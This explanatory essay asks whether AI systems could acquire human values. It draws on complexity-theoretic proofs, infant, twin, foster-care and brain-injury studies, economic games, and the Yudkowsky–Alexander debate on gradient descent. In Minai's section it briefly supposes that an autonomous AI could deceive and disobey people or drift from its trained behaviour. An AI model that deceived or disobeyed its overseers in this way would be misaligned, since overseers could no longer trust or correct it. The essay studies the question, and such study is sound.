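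The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a source of examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, and almost all computer scientists believe, without proof, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

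Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that solved AI-by-Learning. You could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best of them beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, you could conclude with high confidence that no perfect program existed. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such learning method exists.

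### "But brains exist"

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that brains exist and that thinking may be a form of computation. They grant Dr. Ingenia that a program that behaves like a person exists and may even run fast, but they claim that she cannot find it from data. They therefore do not dispute the in-principle claim. If their argument works for values, it counts against the budget claim, because an intractable search can still succeed given unlimited time.

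A child's learning might answer this argument, though the existence of a finished brain does not. Children pick up language and manners within a few years, largely from examples of what other people do. They can't contradict a theorem about how the required resources grow with $n$, since all children deal with situations of about the same complexity. But van Rooij and colleagues also draw the practical conclusion that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it. Children are good evidence that learning from human examples can take modest resources at human scale, at least for a learner with the right start.

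A defender of the theorem could reply that finding the right starting point is the hard part, since a newborn's brain already contains much of the program Dr. Ingenia is looking for. This is reasonable, but the proof does not establish it.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof at the point where the learning method receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. If it fails on the strange examples from the other problem, nothing follows about whether it works on people. What van Rooij and colleagues proved is roughly that

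$$\forall M \; \exists \mathcal{D}: \; M \text{ fails on } \mathcal{D}$$

where $M$ is a fast learning method. What they needed was

$$\forall M: \; M \text{ fails on } \mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}$$

The paper's appendix does require the method to work regardless of the distribution. The proof can be valid with that requirement, but it then proves that nobody can learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

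Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one can replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can learn to classify the photographs. A neural network learned to do that in 2012. The same argument also "proves" that no machine can learn whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

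Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and what people say mostly follows grammar. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure may do well even though it would fail on arbitrary data. The 2012 network is an example, because its design suited natural images. Nobody has shown that engineers could find a bias that suits all human behaviour. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved the opposite of the theorem.

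One could try to repair the proof by using calculations that people can carry out but that are designed to be unpredictable, though this would be a poor reason to think that human-like AI is out of reach. If a spy encodes messages with a secret random key, no AI can learn to predict the output from the messages alone, but neither can people who know the spy well. A better repair would have to identify some human behaviour that is both impossible to learn and worth learning. It would also have to account for people having small working memories and doing long calculations on paper, where a learner could see the intermediate steps.

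Existing language models make the practical conclusion harder to defend. The theorem's standard is only slightly better than chance, and language models predict the next word of human writing far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that present systems do not meet even this low standard, and that their apparent likeness to people disappears under strict testing. Language models may still differ from people in many ways that strict tests would reveal.

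### Behaviour as a whole and values alone

Even a sound proof that human behaviour as a whole can't be learned might not apply to values. Suppose every behaviour consists of two bits. The first is the output of an unbreakable code, and the second copies one bit of the situation. Nobody can learn to predict the whole behaviour, but the second bit is easy to predict. Similarly, kindness might be easy to learn even if some other part of human behaviour is not.

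Van Rooij and colleagues extend their claim to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception because each is open-ended, meaning that people can use it in an unlimited range of situations. Concern for others is open-ended too, since almost any situation can affect somebody's welfare. But being open-ended does not make something hard to learn. For example, every possible picture has some level of brightness, and a machine can learn to judge it from a handful of them.

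They add that nobody could build a mind piece by piece. If all the pieces were easy to make and easy to join, the whole would be easy to make, which the theorem rules out. This argument is valid given the theorem, but it implies only that at least one piece is hard to make or that the pieces are hard to join. It does not show that values are the hard piece.

The theorem's test also doesn't measure what a developer of a caring machine wants. A program that behaved exactly like a randomly chosen person would pass, even though it would sometimes lie and occasionally be cruel. A machine that cared deeply about people but never slept, ate or lost its temper would often behave in ways that no person does. Because the test measures only behaviour, it could not distinguish a machine that holds a value from one that predicts what people with that value would do.

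### Perfect alignment

In *Bounded Alignment*, a position paper with no formal proof, Minai (2025) argues that a machine with general intelligence cannot be perfectly aligned with people "even in principle". He separates the attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience and honesty, from those that make it useful, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all the useful attributes, because otherwise it would keep asking for instructions. But a creative, autonomous agent could also deceive and disobey people, and what it learned after leaving the factory could weaken its original good behaviour. He concludes that designers have to give up some safety to get a useful machine.

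In Minai's view, the best anyone can hope for is bounded alignment, in which almost everyone affected by the agent finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. Minai bases this standard on well-behaved people and trained animals, and says that nobody expects either to be perfect.

No human being is perfectly aligned with everyone else, so people are not a counterexample to Minai's claim, but they are only weak evidence for it. The lack of an example in one species does not show that something is impossible, and Minai expects artificial minds to be far stranger to us than any animal. The more they differ from people, the less we can conclude about them from human failings. Minai also mentions a simpler reason why perfect alignment with everyone is impossible. People want incompatible things, so no machine could be aligned with all of them, whatever its intelligence.

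Human beings do count against one step of the argument, because people can be able to do harm without being disposed to do it. A surgeon knows many ways to kill a patient, and that knowledge is part of what makes her useful, but her patients are safe because she does not want to kill them. So a machine could have all of Minai's useful attributes without being dangerous, if it cared about people and kept caring as it learned. He is right that nobody can guarantee this, but that does not make it impossible.

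*The Pursuit of General Intelligence and the Limits of Robust Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a summary by the same authors, says that a generally intelligent system may come to diverge from human norms, and that such divergence is "a logical consequence" of the properties that make its intelligence open-ended. If this means that every such mind must abandon human norms, the many intelligent people who keep to them are counterexamples. If it means only that such a mind might abandon them, people are good evidence for the claim, but it is no longer an impossibility claim.

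Minai also takes human upbringing as a model for building better AI. Developers now train a network on vast amounts of data and then correct its behaviour, which he compares to civilising an adult who grew up among wolves. He would instead teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do, with each lesson suited to what the learner can already understand. He therefore does not deny that machines could acquire human values in the imperfect way that people hold them, which is all the in-principle claim requires.

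Whether the ordinary human standard is good enough depends on how many decisions an agent makes. If it makes a thousand a day and one in a million is unacceptable, it will do something unacceptable about once every three years. That would be an excellent record for a person, but a million copies of the same agent would do a thousand unacceptable things a day.

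## What studies of children, twins and brain injury show about how values are acquired

The argument from human beings starts from the facts that brains learn and that most people come to hold human values. These facts do not show that people learn their values, because some human traits, such as teeth, develop without being learned. If concern for others develops the same way, then evolution built it, and an AI developer could conclude little from children about what training can do.

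Researchers can't raise babies without kindness to settle how people acquire values, although one group did something close to the reverse. Otherwise, they have to rely on studies of babies who have had little time to learn, twins, people with brain damage, and people from different societies.

### The puppet on the hill

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies of six and ten months a puppet show in which a Climber tried and failed to get up a steep hill. Sometimes a Helper bumped it up from below, and sometimes a Hinderer bumped it down from above. Once the babies were used to both events, they could reach for either the Helper or the Hinderer, and nearly all reached for the Helper. In further tests, babies preferred a Helper to a neutral puppet and a neutral puppet to a Hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom thought that this ability to judge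 others by how they treat someone else might be a foundation for moral thought, and that its early appearance supported the idea that the ability is a biological adaptation.

Even if the result is right, liking helpers differs from holding a value. All social animals benefit from knowing who is likely to help them, and even a swindler prefers to be around generous people. Infants may also have learned to like helpful figures from six months of being fed and comforted.

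Other researchers suspected that the babies may simply have liked whichever puppet was present when the Climber bounced at the top of the hill, rather than judging the puppets' behaviour. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) compared the two explanations and concluded that the direction of the Climber's gaze mattered. Babies preferred the Helper when the Climber looked towards the top of the hill, as if it wanted to get there.

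Attempts to repeat the original result have often failed. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months using animated videos, with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Exactly 16 reached for the Helper. That is hard to reconcile with a preference as strong as the one found in 2007, but 32 infants are too few to rule out a modest one. If 60% of all infants preferred helpers, half or fewer of the infants in a sample of 32 would still choose the Helper about one time in six.

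ManyBabies, a consortium founded in 2015 to repeat infant experiments in many laboratories at once, ran a much larger test as its fourth project. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025) reports the results. More than thirty laboratories ran the hill experiment from a common script on several hundred babies aged about five to ten months, and roughly half of the babies chose the Helper, as expected by chance. The strong preference reported in 2007 therefore probably does not exist, at least for this puppet show at this age.

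A weaker preference may still exist. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a newer study, measured where infants looked instead of which puppet they grabbed, and used a story about a ball instead of a hill. The infants looked more at helpers, but did not reliably judge characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. The researchers suggest that looking may be a more sensitive measure, since an infant reaches only once and must choose one puppet. A review of the consortium's first decade, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, concludes that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone will not fix the limits of current methods.

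Babies are therefore poor evidence for or against innate morality. A trait can be absent at six months and still develop without being learned, as beards do.

### How to compute heritability from twins

Most research on caring is about older children, because babies can do little for anyone. Psychologists say that children have callous-unemotional traits if they feel little guilt and have little concern for other people's feelings. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) measured these traits by asking mothers seven questions, such as whether the child is considerate, is kind to younger children, and feels guilty after doing something wrong. Each answer is worth up to two points, so the most callous score is 14. The average seven-year-old scored about 3, which fits the premise that most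 children come to care, though the scores depend on mothers' opinions.

The study covered 8,958 pairs of twins in England and Wales, whose mothers rated them at up to four ages between 7 and 16. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of either kind grow up in the same family at the same time. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the extra similarity presumably comes from their genes.

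To turn this into a number, let $a^2$ be the share of the differences between children that comes from genes. Let $c^2$ be the share that comes from surroundings that make twins alike, such as the family's neighbourhood, and $e^2$ the share from everything that makes twins in one family differ, including errors of measurement. The correlations between twins should then be

$$r_{\text{identical}} = a^2 + c^2 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + c^2$$

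Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives the heritability:

$$a^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

At age seven, the correlation was 0.65 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, so the heritability is twice the difference, or 2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60. Shared surroundings account for 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, and everything else accounts for 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The same calculation works for the other ages.

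| Age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes ($a^2$) | Shared surroundings ($c^2$) | Everything else ($e^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Takahashi and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model, which gives similar figures (0.655 at age 7). They also estimated each child's underlying level across all four ages, which removes much of the measurement error, and put the heritability of that level at 76.5%. The heritability of change, meaning whether a child grew more or less callous over the years, was 43.6%, and most of that came from genes other than those that influence the underlying level. Scores changed considerably, with a correlation of only 0.31 between ages 7 and 16.

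Mothers might exaggerate how alike identical twins are, so it helps that teachers' ratings give similar results. In 2005 Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings to study seven-year-olds from the same twin project who had very high scores. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* lists their heritability estimate for high callous-unemotional traits as 0.67. The estimate was 0.81 for children who were also badly behaved, but only 0.30 for badly behaved children without the traits. This would suggest that a child who hits people and feels sorry afterwards has a different problem from one who does not feel sorry. But the margins of error are wide, and the true value behind the 0.30 estimate could be anything from zero to 0.70.

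Results for prosocial behaviour, such as helping and comforting, are broadly similar, as expected, since several of the questions about callousness are questions about kindness with the scoring reversed. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin studied the same twins between the ages of two and seven. They found that as the children grew older, genes accounted for more of the differences in prosocial behaviour and the shared family environment accounted for less.

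The formula assumes that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal twins. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this raises their correlation by $d$, the formula gives $a^2 + 2d$ instead of the true heritability, $a^2$. With $d = 0.05$, it would give 0.60 when the true heritability is 0.50.

Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, avoided this assumption by comparing the DNA of unrelated children. Their estimate of genetic influence was close to zero, although the twin method gave a high figure in the same sample. The DNA method detects only the summed effects of common genetic variants, so rare variants, particular combinations of genes or a flaw in the twin estimates could explain the gap. Adoption studies support at least some genetic influence, since the children of antisocial parents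 are more likely to be callous even when other people adopt them at birth.

### Why heritability does not measure learning

A heritability of 60% for concern for others means that genetic differences account for 60% of the variation in that trait among children in one population. It does not measure how much of any one child's concern is inborn and how much is learned.

Suppose a child's concern for others is $u + g$, where $u$ comes from upbringing and $g$ from genes, and the two are independent. Then

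$$\text{heritability} = \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(g) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

In a town where every child has the same loving upbringing, $u$ might be 10 for all of them while $g$ varies between −1 and 1. Upbringing does not vary, so heritability is 100%, even though each child gets ten points of concern from upbringing and at most one from genes. If some families began to neglect their children, heritability would fall, although children would still learn in the same way.

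Low heritability can also mislead, because it doesn't show that a trait is learned. People don't learn to have ten fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because almost everyone is born with ten, and many of those who have fewer lost them in accidents.

Genes can also work through learning. A baby who likes looking at faces may get more smiles in return and more practice at reading feelings, and the whole result counts as genetic in a twin study. Takahashi and colleagues speculate that the genes behind a child's basic level of callousness affect temperament, including how strongly the child reacts to emotions and shares other people's feelings. If so, those genes influence what the child learns from other people.

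A developer could run the same calculation on neural networks. If she trained a hundred networks with different designs on the same data, most of the differences between them would come from their designs, even though each network had learned everything it could do. So a high heritability of caring is compatible with the gradient-descent claim. But high heritability also suggests that the learner's design matters. Among children with roughly similar upbringings, much of the difference between the callous and the kind seems to be genetic, and nobody knows whether present networks have an equivalent of whatever the kind children started with.

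Identical twins raised in the same home do not turn out the same either. Even in the estimates with less measurement error, 21.7% of the variation in callousness came from influences that identical twins do not share. The evidence that parenting is one of these influences is mixed. In one study of identical twins, the twin who received harsher treatment was more callous, but everything was measured at one time, so the parents may have been reacting to the more difficult child. Another study followed identical twins over time, allowed for how callous they already were, and found no effect of harsh parenting. Some researchers suspect that much of the difference is chance. This should discourage a developer who hopes to repeat a successful training run, because identical twins raised together are the closest natural equivalent to a repeated run, and they often turn out noticeably different.

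### Foster care in Bucharest

In April 2001, researchers began the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an orphanage. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that they recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions in Bucharest. They excluded children with genetic syndromes, signs of fetal alcohol syndrome, or abnormally large or small heads. They then drew names from a hat to place half of the children with foster families they had found and trained. The other half stayed in the ordinary care system.

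This trial is valuable because chance alone, through a draw from a hat, decided which of the 136 children got a family. Children in orphanages may differ from children at home in many other ways, including the genes they got from their parents, so comparing those two groups cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of where the children live.

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) compared 95 of the children, when they were nearly 13, with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. The children who had started life in an institution were more callous. Among the boys in that group, those randomly assigned to foster families were less callous than those left in ordinary care.

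Humphreys and colleagues also found that what made the difference was how the caregiver responded when the child was upset, not how warm the caregiver was in general. This finding is less secure, because nobody assigned caregivers at random to be responsive, and a calmer child may be easier to comfort.

The comparison based on the random draw is weaker than one would like. The researchers could not assess 41 of the original 136 children. If the remaining 95 were spread evenly across boys and girls and across the two groups, each group had only about two dozen boys. A study that compares many things can also find a result for boys alone by chance. Humphreys later told MDedge that the trial had produced no strong evidence of sex differences overall, although she was talking about other outcomes, such as intelligence and psychiatric symptoms. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*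 (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the two groups did not differ on average scores. They differed at the extreme, where children in ordinary care were about seven times as likely to pass a cut-off for high callousness.

But the trial probably understates the effect a family can have. The researchers did not interfere with later placements, and they analysed all children by the group they were first assigned to, even if they later moved. If a quarter of the ordinary-care group had found good families straight away, the measured difference between the groups would be three quarters of the real effect.

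The Bucharest trial and the British twin study can both be right, although their results seem to conflict. In the trial, living with a family rather than in an orphanage made a difference. In the twin study, shared surroundings explained some of the differences in callousness between children at ages 9, 12 and 16, but almost none of the differences in their underlying level of callousness. Ordinary British families differ much less from each other than a family differs from an orphanage. In the formula with $u$ and $g$, $\text{Var}(u)$ is therefore small in the twin study even if upbringing does a lot for every child.

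The trial could mean that caregivers teach concern for others, so a child without caregivers never learns it. Or it could mean that concern develops by itself unless something suppresses it. In the same way, kittens raised in the dark see badly, even though no one teaches kittens to see. Pasalich and colleagues describe two kinds of callous children. Some seem to have muted emotions from the start, for partly genetic reasons. Others react strongly but have learned to switch their feelings off after abuse or neglect, and these children tend to be more anxious. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* that few researchers had directly tested whether the two kinds have these different origins.

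If caregivers teach concern, an AI developer could hope to copy the lessons, but if they only protect a concern that would have grown anyway, the same lessons might do nothing for a network that has none to protect. Many children from orphanages show normal empathy for their age, which slightly favours the view that caregivers only protect concern, though even a poor orphanage has other children and some adults who are kind.

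### Injured before the lessons began

Unlike the Bucharest trial, which changed children's upbringing, brain injuries sometimes change the brain while leaving the upbringing intact. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two young adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 18 months old. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings. They nevertheless lied, stole and attacked people, showed little remorse, and did not respond to punishment.

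Adults who suffer similar damage also start to behave irresponsibly, but they can usually still say what a decent person would do and reason about a moral dilemma much as other adults do. The two people with early injuries could do neither, and reasoned about moral questions at the level of a young child, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

The adult cases show that a human being, and not only a hypothetical chatbot, can know a value without being moved by it. These people had acquired both the knowledge and the motivation through a normal upbringing, and an injury took away much of the motivation but left the knowledge. In the early cases, the damage seems to have prevented the learning itself. A young brain can often make up for an injury, and many children who lose important language areas still learn to speak. In these cases, the rest of the brain did not make up for the damage,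 even with fifteen or twenty more years of family life. That is a reason to think that moral learning depends on specific parts of the brain, and that a general ability to learn is not enough.

This is only a modest reason, because there were just two patients, nobody could measure what they would have been like without the injuries, and children who recover well from such injuries are less likely to come to a neurologist's attention. The cases also don't show that values are innate and stored in the damaged area. The damage may instead have impaired the patients' ability to learn values. For example, the area may connect the memory of what happened after an action with a feeling about it, in which case a person without it would have trouble learning from punishment of any kind.

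### When children start to share like their neighbours

The content of values is easier to trace to learning, because it differs between societies. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House and colleagues (2020) had children and adults in eight diverse societies choose whether to share with someone else and keep less for themselves. They also asked adults which choice was right. Adults' generosity depended on what others in their society considered right.

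Young children shared in much the same way in all eight societies. In middle childhood, roughly between the ages of six and eleven, their choices began to diverge and to resemble those of the adults around them. In a separate test, the researchers told children which choices were right or wrong before they chose. Children paid more attention to such rules as they got older, and this change came at around the same ages in every society.

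House and colleagues concluded that people everywhere develop a readiness to follow norms, and that different norms then lead to different behaviour. The word "values" tends to cover both the readiness and the norms. Children clearly learn the norms, but the readiness probably has an innate basis, because it develops on such a similar timetable across societies. It could instead come from some experience common to childhood everywhere, such as spending more time with other children.

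The study compared children of different ages instead of following the same ones, so it cannot show when any particular child changed. It also cannot show whether children who follow a sharing norm care about the person who receives the food or money. A child may share because others will approve, as with the biscuit. But if people acquire much of their morality by adopting whatever their group considers correct, a developer needs to worry about where a machine gets its norms, because a machine that learns this way will adopt cruel customs as easily as kind ones.

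### Good behaviour with and without punishment

So far, the upbringing $E$ has meant childhood. But adults live among police, employers and neighbours who gossip. Economists use a public-goods game to test how much of adults' good behaviour depends on these outside pressures.

Four players each receive 20 tokens. A player can keep them or put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the one who put it in. If player $i$ contributes $g_i$, that player ends up with

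$$20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

Each player gets 32 if everyone contributes everything and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had students play this game several times, with new partners in every round. When players had no way to punish each other, they contributed a fair amount at first and then less and less. When they could see what each person had contributed and pay one token to take three away from somebody, contributions rose. If the three contributors in the example each spend three tokens on punishing the free rider, that player loses 27 and ends up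 with 17, less than the 32 that contributing would have brought.

The players who punished gained nothing by it, since they would not meet the same person again. So people brought the wish to punish free riders to the game, and the experimenters only provided the means. An institution like this depends on people's values as well as replacing them.

Punishment also makes those values harder to see. Suppose a player gives the other players' money a weight of $w$ compared with their own, and expects to lose $f$ in fines for each token held back. Contributing a token is worthwhile if

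$$0.4 + 1.2\,w + f \ge 1$$

because the other three players together receive 1.2 tokens. Without fines, $w$ has to be at least 0.5, so the player must care about the others half as much as about themselves. With a fine of 0.6 per token, someone who cares about nobody will contribute everything. An observer who sees only the second game cannot tell this player from a generous one.

Many players contribute as long as others do and stop when they see someone taking advantage of them, so the decline in contributions without punishment does not show that most people are selfish underneath. Their sense of fairness is a real value, but it leads to cooperation only when something restrains free riders.

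Punishment does not always help, however. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran the game with students in sixteen cities from Boston to Muscat. In some cities, players mostly punished those who gave little. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had given more than the punisher, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. Where this was common, the opportunity to punish did little to increase cooperation. This kind of punishment was more common in societies where surveys found weak disapproval of things like tax evasion and where the rule of law was weak. This is a correlation across only sixteen groups of students, so it does not show whether weak institutions cause spiteful punishment or the reverse. But the differences between cities do show that people with much the same brains and the same opportunity to punish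 can reach very different levels of cooperation.

The trustworthy people a developer points to are therefore often people whom others can watch and punish. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a position paper with no experiments of its own, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to other people, and that modern AI systems act without these constraints. Developers might build such constraints for machines, but if a network behaved well because of them, that would be evidence that the constraints work, not that the network has good values.

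### Parts of the human example

The evidence for innate dispositions and learning abilities is stronger than the evidence for innate moral beliefs. The twin studies suggest that children start with different dispositions to care, and the early brain injuries suggest that moral learning needs particular parts of the brain. Neither kind of study shows that a newborn has any opinion about right and wrong. The puppet experiments were the best attempt to find such an opinion, and the largest of them found no evidence of one. How much of these dispositions and abilities a genome could specify is a separate dispute.

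Concern for others suffered both in Anderson's patients, who had good homes but damaged brains, and in the Bucharest children, who had bad beginnings but, as far as their doctors could tell, no such damage. So neither a healthy brain nor a good home seems to be reliably enough by itself, and their effects may not simply add. In the adoption studies that Takahashi and colleagues cite, warm and consistent adoptive parents weakened the effect of an inherited risk. If concern is closer to the product of upbringing and innate factors than to their sum, no particular percentage of it is innate. For example, if the two factors are 5 and 2, their product is 10, and setting either to zero makes the product zero.

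A developer defending the current-methods claim therefore cannot treat humans as general-purpose learners who picked up kindness from examples. She would have to give her network a substitute for the child's innate dispositions, or show that training can work without them. The evidence is a bigger problem for the budget claim, because results vary even with a human brain and a human family, and part of the reliability people count on in adults comes from lifelong enforcement.

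## Whether gradient descent could replace evolution and childhood

If concern for others needs both an innate disposition and an upbringing, as the evidence from children suggests, a developer who wants a caring network has to find a substitute for each. She has gradient descent, a large body of data, and whatever structure she writes into the network before training. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that an imitation childhood cannot make up for the absence of what a child is born with. Most of his critics agree that children are born with a lot, but they disagree with him about what it is and whether engineers could write it down.

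### The lever and the machinery

Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) begins with a television plot he had heard about second-hand. A starship captain boards an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. He finds a lever on the bridge, concludes that it makes the ship dematerialise, and pries it off. When he takes it back to his own ship, that ship can dematerialise too. A real lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled would still be on the alien ship.

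Yudkowsky thinks that people make the captain's mistake when they propose to give an AI loving parents and a kind, occasionally strict, upbringing. Such treatment works on human babies because they have evolved machinery that responds to it. People overlook this machinery because every child has it, and they credit the treatment because it differs from family to family. A fish raised among Mormons would not become a Mormon, and a program that only maximises the number of paper clips would go on doing so however lovingly its programmers raised it.

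In the same essay, Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible in principle. He is "reasonably confident" that silicon can do what carbon does, and says that people could study the alien machinery in his analogy and one day understand it. He objects only to copying an input, such as a loving upbringing, without the machinery that responds to it.

He compares two animals with fur coats to show how much machinery a response to upbringing needs. One grows a thick coat whatever the weather, and the other grows it only in the cold. The second animal needs more from its genes, which have to provide the coat, a sensor for cold and a connection between them, although it can look simpler because the cold seems to produce the coat. By the same reasoning, a machine that becomes kind if people treat it well is harder to build than one that is kind regardless, so anyone who can't build the second machine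 can't build the first.

The comparison holds for coats because the genes have to describe the whole coat in either case. It fails when the surroundings can supply the content. A genome that made every baby speak English from birth would have to contain the English vocabulary, while one that makes babies learn whatever language they hear does not. The details of our values may be like English in this respect, since children pick up their society's norms about sharing. A developer might therefore find it easier to build a machine that learns what kindness requires than to write out those requirements. But she would still have to make the machine want to be kind, and Yudkowsky's point still applies there. When a reader asked him whether a grown AI would at least depend on how people had raised it, he replied that its upbringing would affect it in whatever way its programmers had arranged.

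### From Lego to loss functions

Alexander began the 2022 conversation by asking why an AI would learn only "don't get caught stealing" when most children learn more than that. Yudkowsky answered that several things would go wrong at once, and that making one or even three of them go as they do in children would not be enough. He repeated the comparison with fur coats and added that each child comes with a set of ready-made pieces, like Lego, which the right upbringing gets the child to assemble into something like ordinary decency. He said the Soviet Union failed to raise a selfless new kind of human being because no treatment can produce pieces that children don't already have.

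Alexander suggested that the box might be nearly empty, and that a five-year-old who always gets caught stealing might settle on "never steal" and then never revise the rule. Yudkowsky rejected this, citing the Soviet failure, an experiment called the Wason selection task, and "the entire field of experimental psychology".

In the Wason task, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is that a card with an even number on one side is red on the other, but right when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, although the logic is identical. The usual explanation is that evolution equipped people to detect cheats.

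One commenter tried the task on a language model of the time. The model failed the standard version all ten times, but succeeded nine times out of ten when the commenter changed the rule to one about keeping hands off hot stoves, which involves no cheating. So a learner can show much the same pattern without an evolved cheat detector, perhaps because familiar situations are easier to reason about. The test was small, and the model had learned from the writing of people who may have such detectors, but it still weakens the inference from the human result to an innate mechanism. The Soviet example is weak too, since nobody ran it as a careful experiment.

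Alexander then granted that morality has an innate basis and asked where it came from. He wondered whether evolution had made simpler animals moral because they weren't smart enough to use a rule like "unless I get caught", and whether people had inherited that morality. Yudkowsky thought this fit a wider pattern. A mutation can more easily make an animal dislike rotten food than make it pursue genetic fitness and know how food affects fitness. Evolution therefore produced many separate feelings, which gave people what he called an internal language in which a person's morality can be written. He added that people do have an imperfect version of the "unless I get caught" rule, as children show when they test what they can get away with.

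According to Yudkowsky, this language reflects the particular conditions in which it evolved. Our ancestors dealt with the same partners repeatedly, knew each other's reputations imperfectly, and competed at deceiving and at spotting deceivers, with neither side ever quite winning. The way to get human beings again would be to "rerun something a lot like Earth", which both men thought would be wrong to do to creatures that can suffer. Developers will use gradient descent instead, and Yudkowsky said that "nothing you put into the loss function for gradient descent will produce humans". (The loss function is the measured error, $L(\theta)$.)

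Taken literally, this is false if any setting of a network's parameters would make it behave like a person. Call that setting $\theta^*$ and let the error be the distance from it:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

With a step size of 0.1, each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so enough repetitions bring gradient descent as close to $\theta^*$ as anyone likes. A developer would already have to know $\theta^*$ to write down this error, but the example shows that gradient descent itself is not the obstacle. Yudkowsky's claim must therefore be that no error developers can measure leads to $\theta^*$, which is a claim about what developers know and can observe.

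### Seven and a half megabytes

Alexander asked what difference it makes whether evolution or gradient descent does the searching. Yudkowsky's answer was about the amount of information that each has to work with. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ MB}$$

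He supposed that 90% of this does nothing and that only a tenth of the remaining 75 MB concerns the wiring of the brain. That leaves 7.5 MB to set up a brain with about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Everything else in an adult brain has to come from the growth and learning that the 7.5 MB starts.

Both percentages are rough guesses. One commenter asked what would follow if the figure were ten or a hundred times larger or smaller, or even 75 terabytes. The table shows the number of synapses per bit of wiring information, and how many lines of computer code the same information would fill at 40 bytes a line.

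| Wiring information | Synapses per bit | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 750 KB | 17 million | 19,000 |
| 7.5 MB | 1.7 million | 190,000 |
| 75 MB | 170,000 | 1.9 million |
| 750 MB (the whole genome) | 17,000 | 19 million |

In every row, the genome is far too small to list the strength of each synapse. Storing six bits per synapse would take 75 terabytes. With a genome that large, a baby might not need to learn anything, but no genome is anywhere near that size. So this part of the argument does not depend on the guesses.

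The estimate does not show that the rest of the brain is learned. A short program can print a billion digits of pi without learning anything, and a genome can likewise build a large, regular structure from a short set of instructions. Treating DNA as a file of instructions may also be misleading. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. Its effects depend on the cell around it, so counting base pairs gives at best a limit on how much one genome can differ from another.

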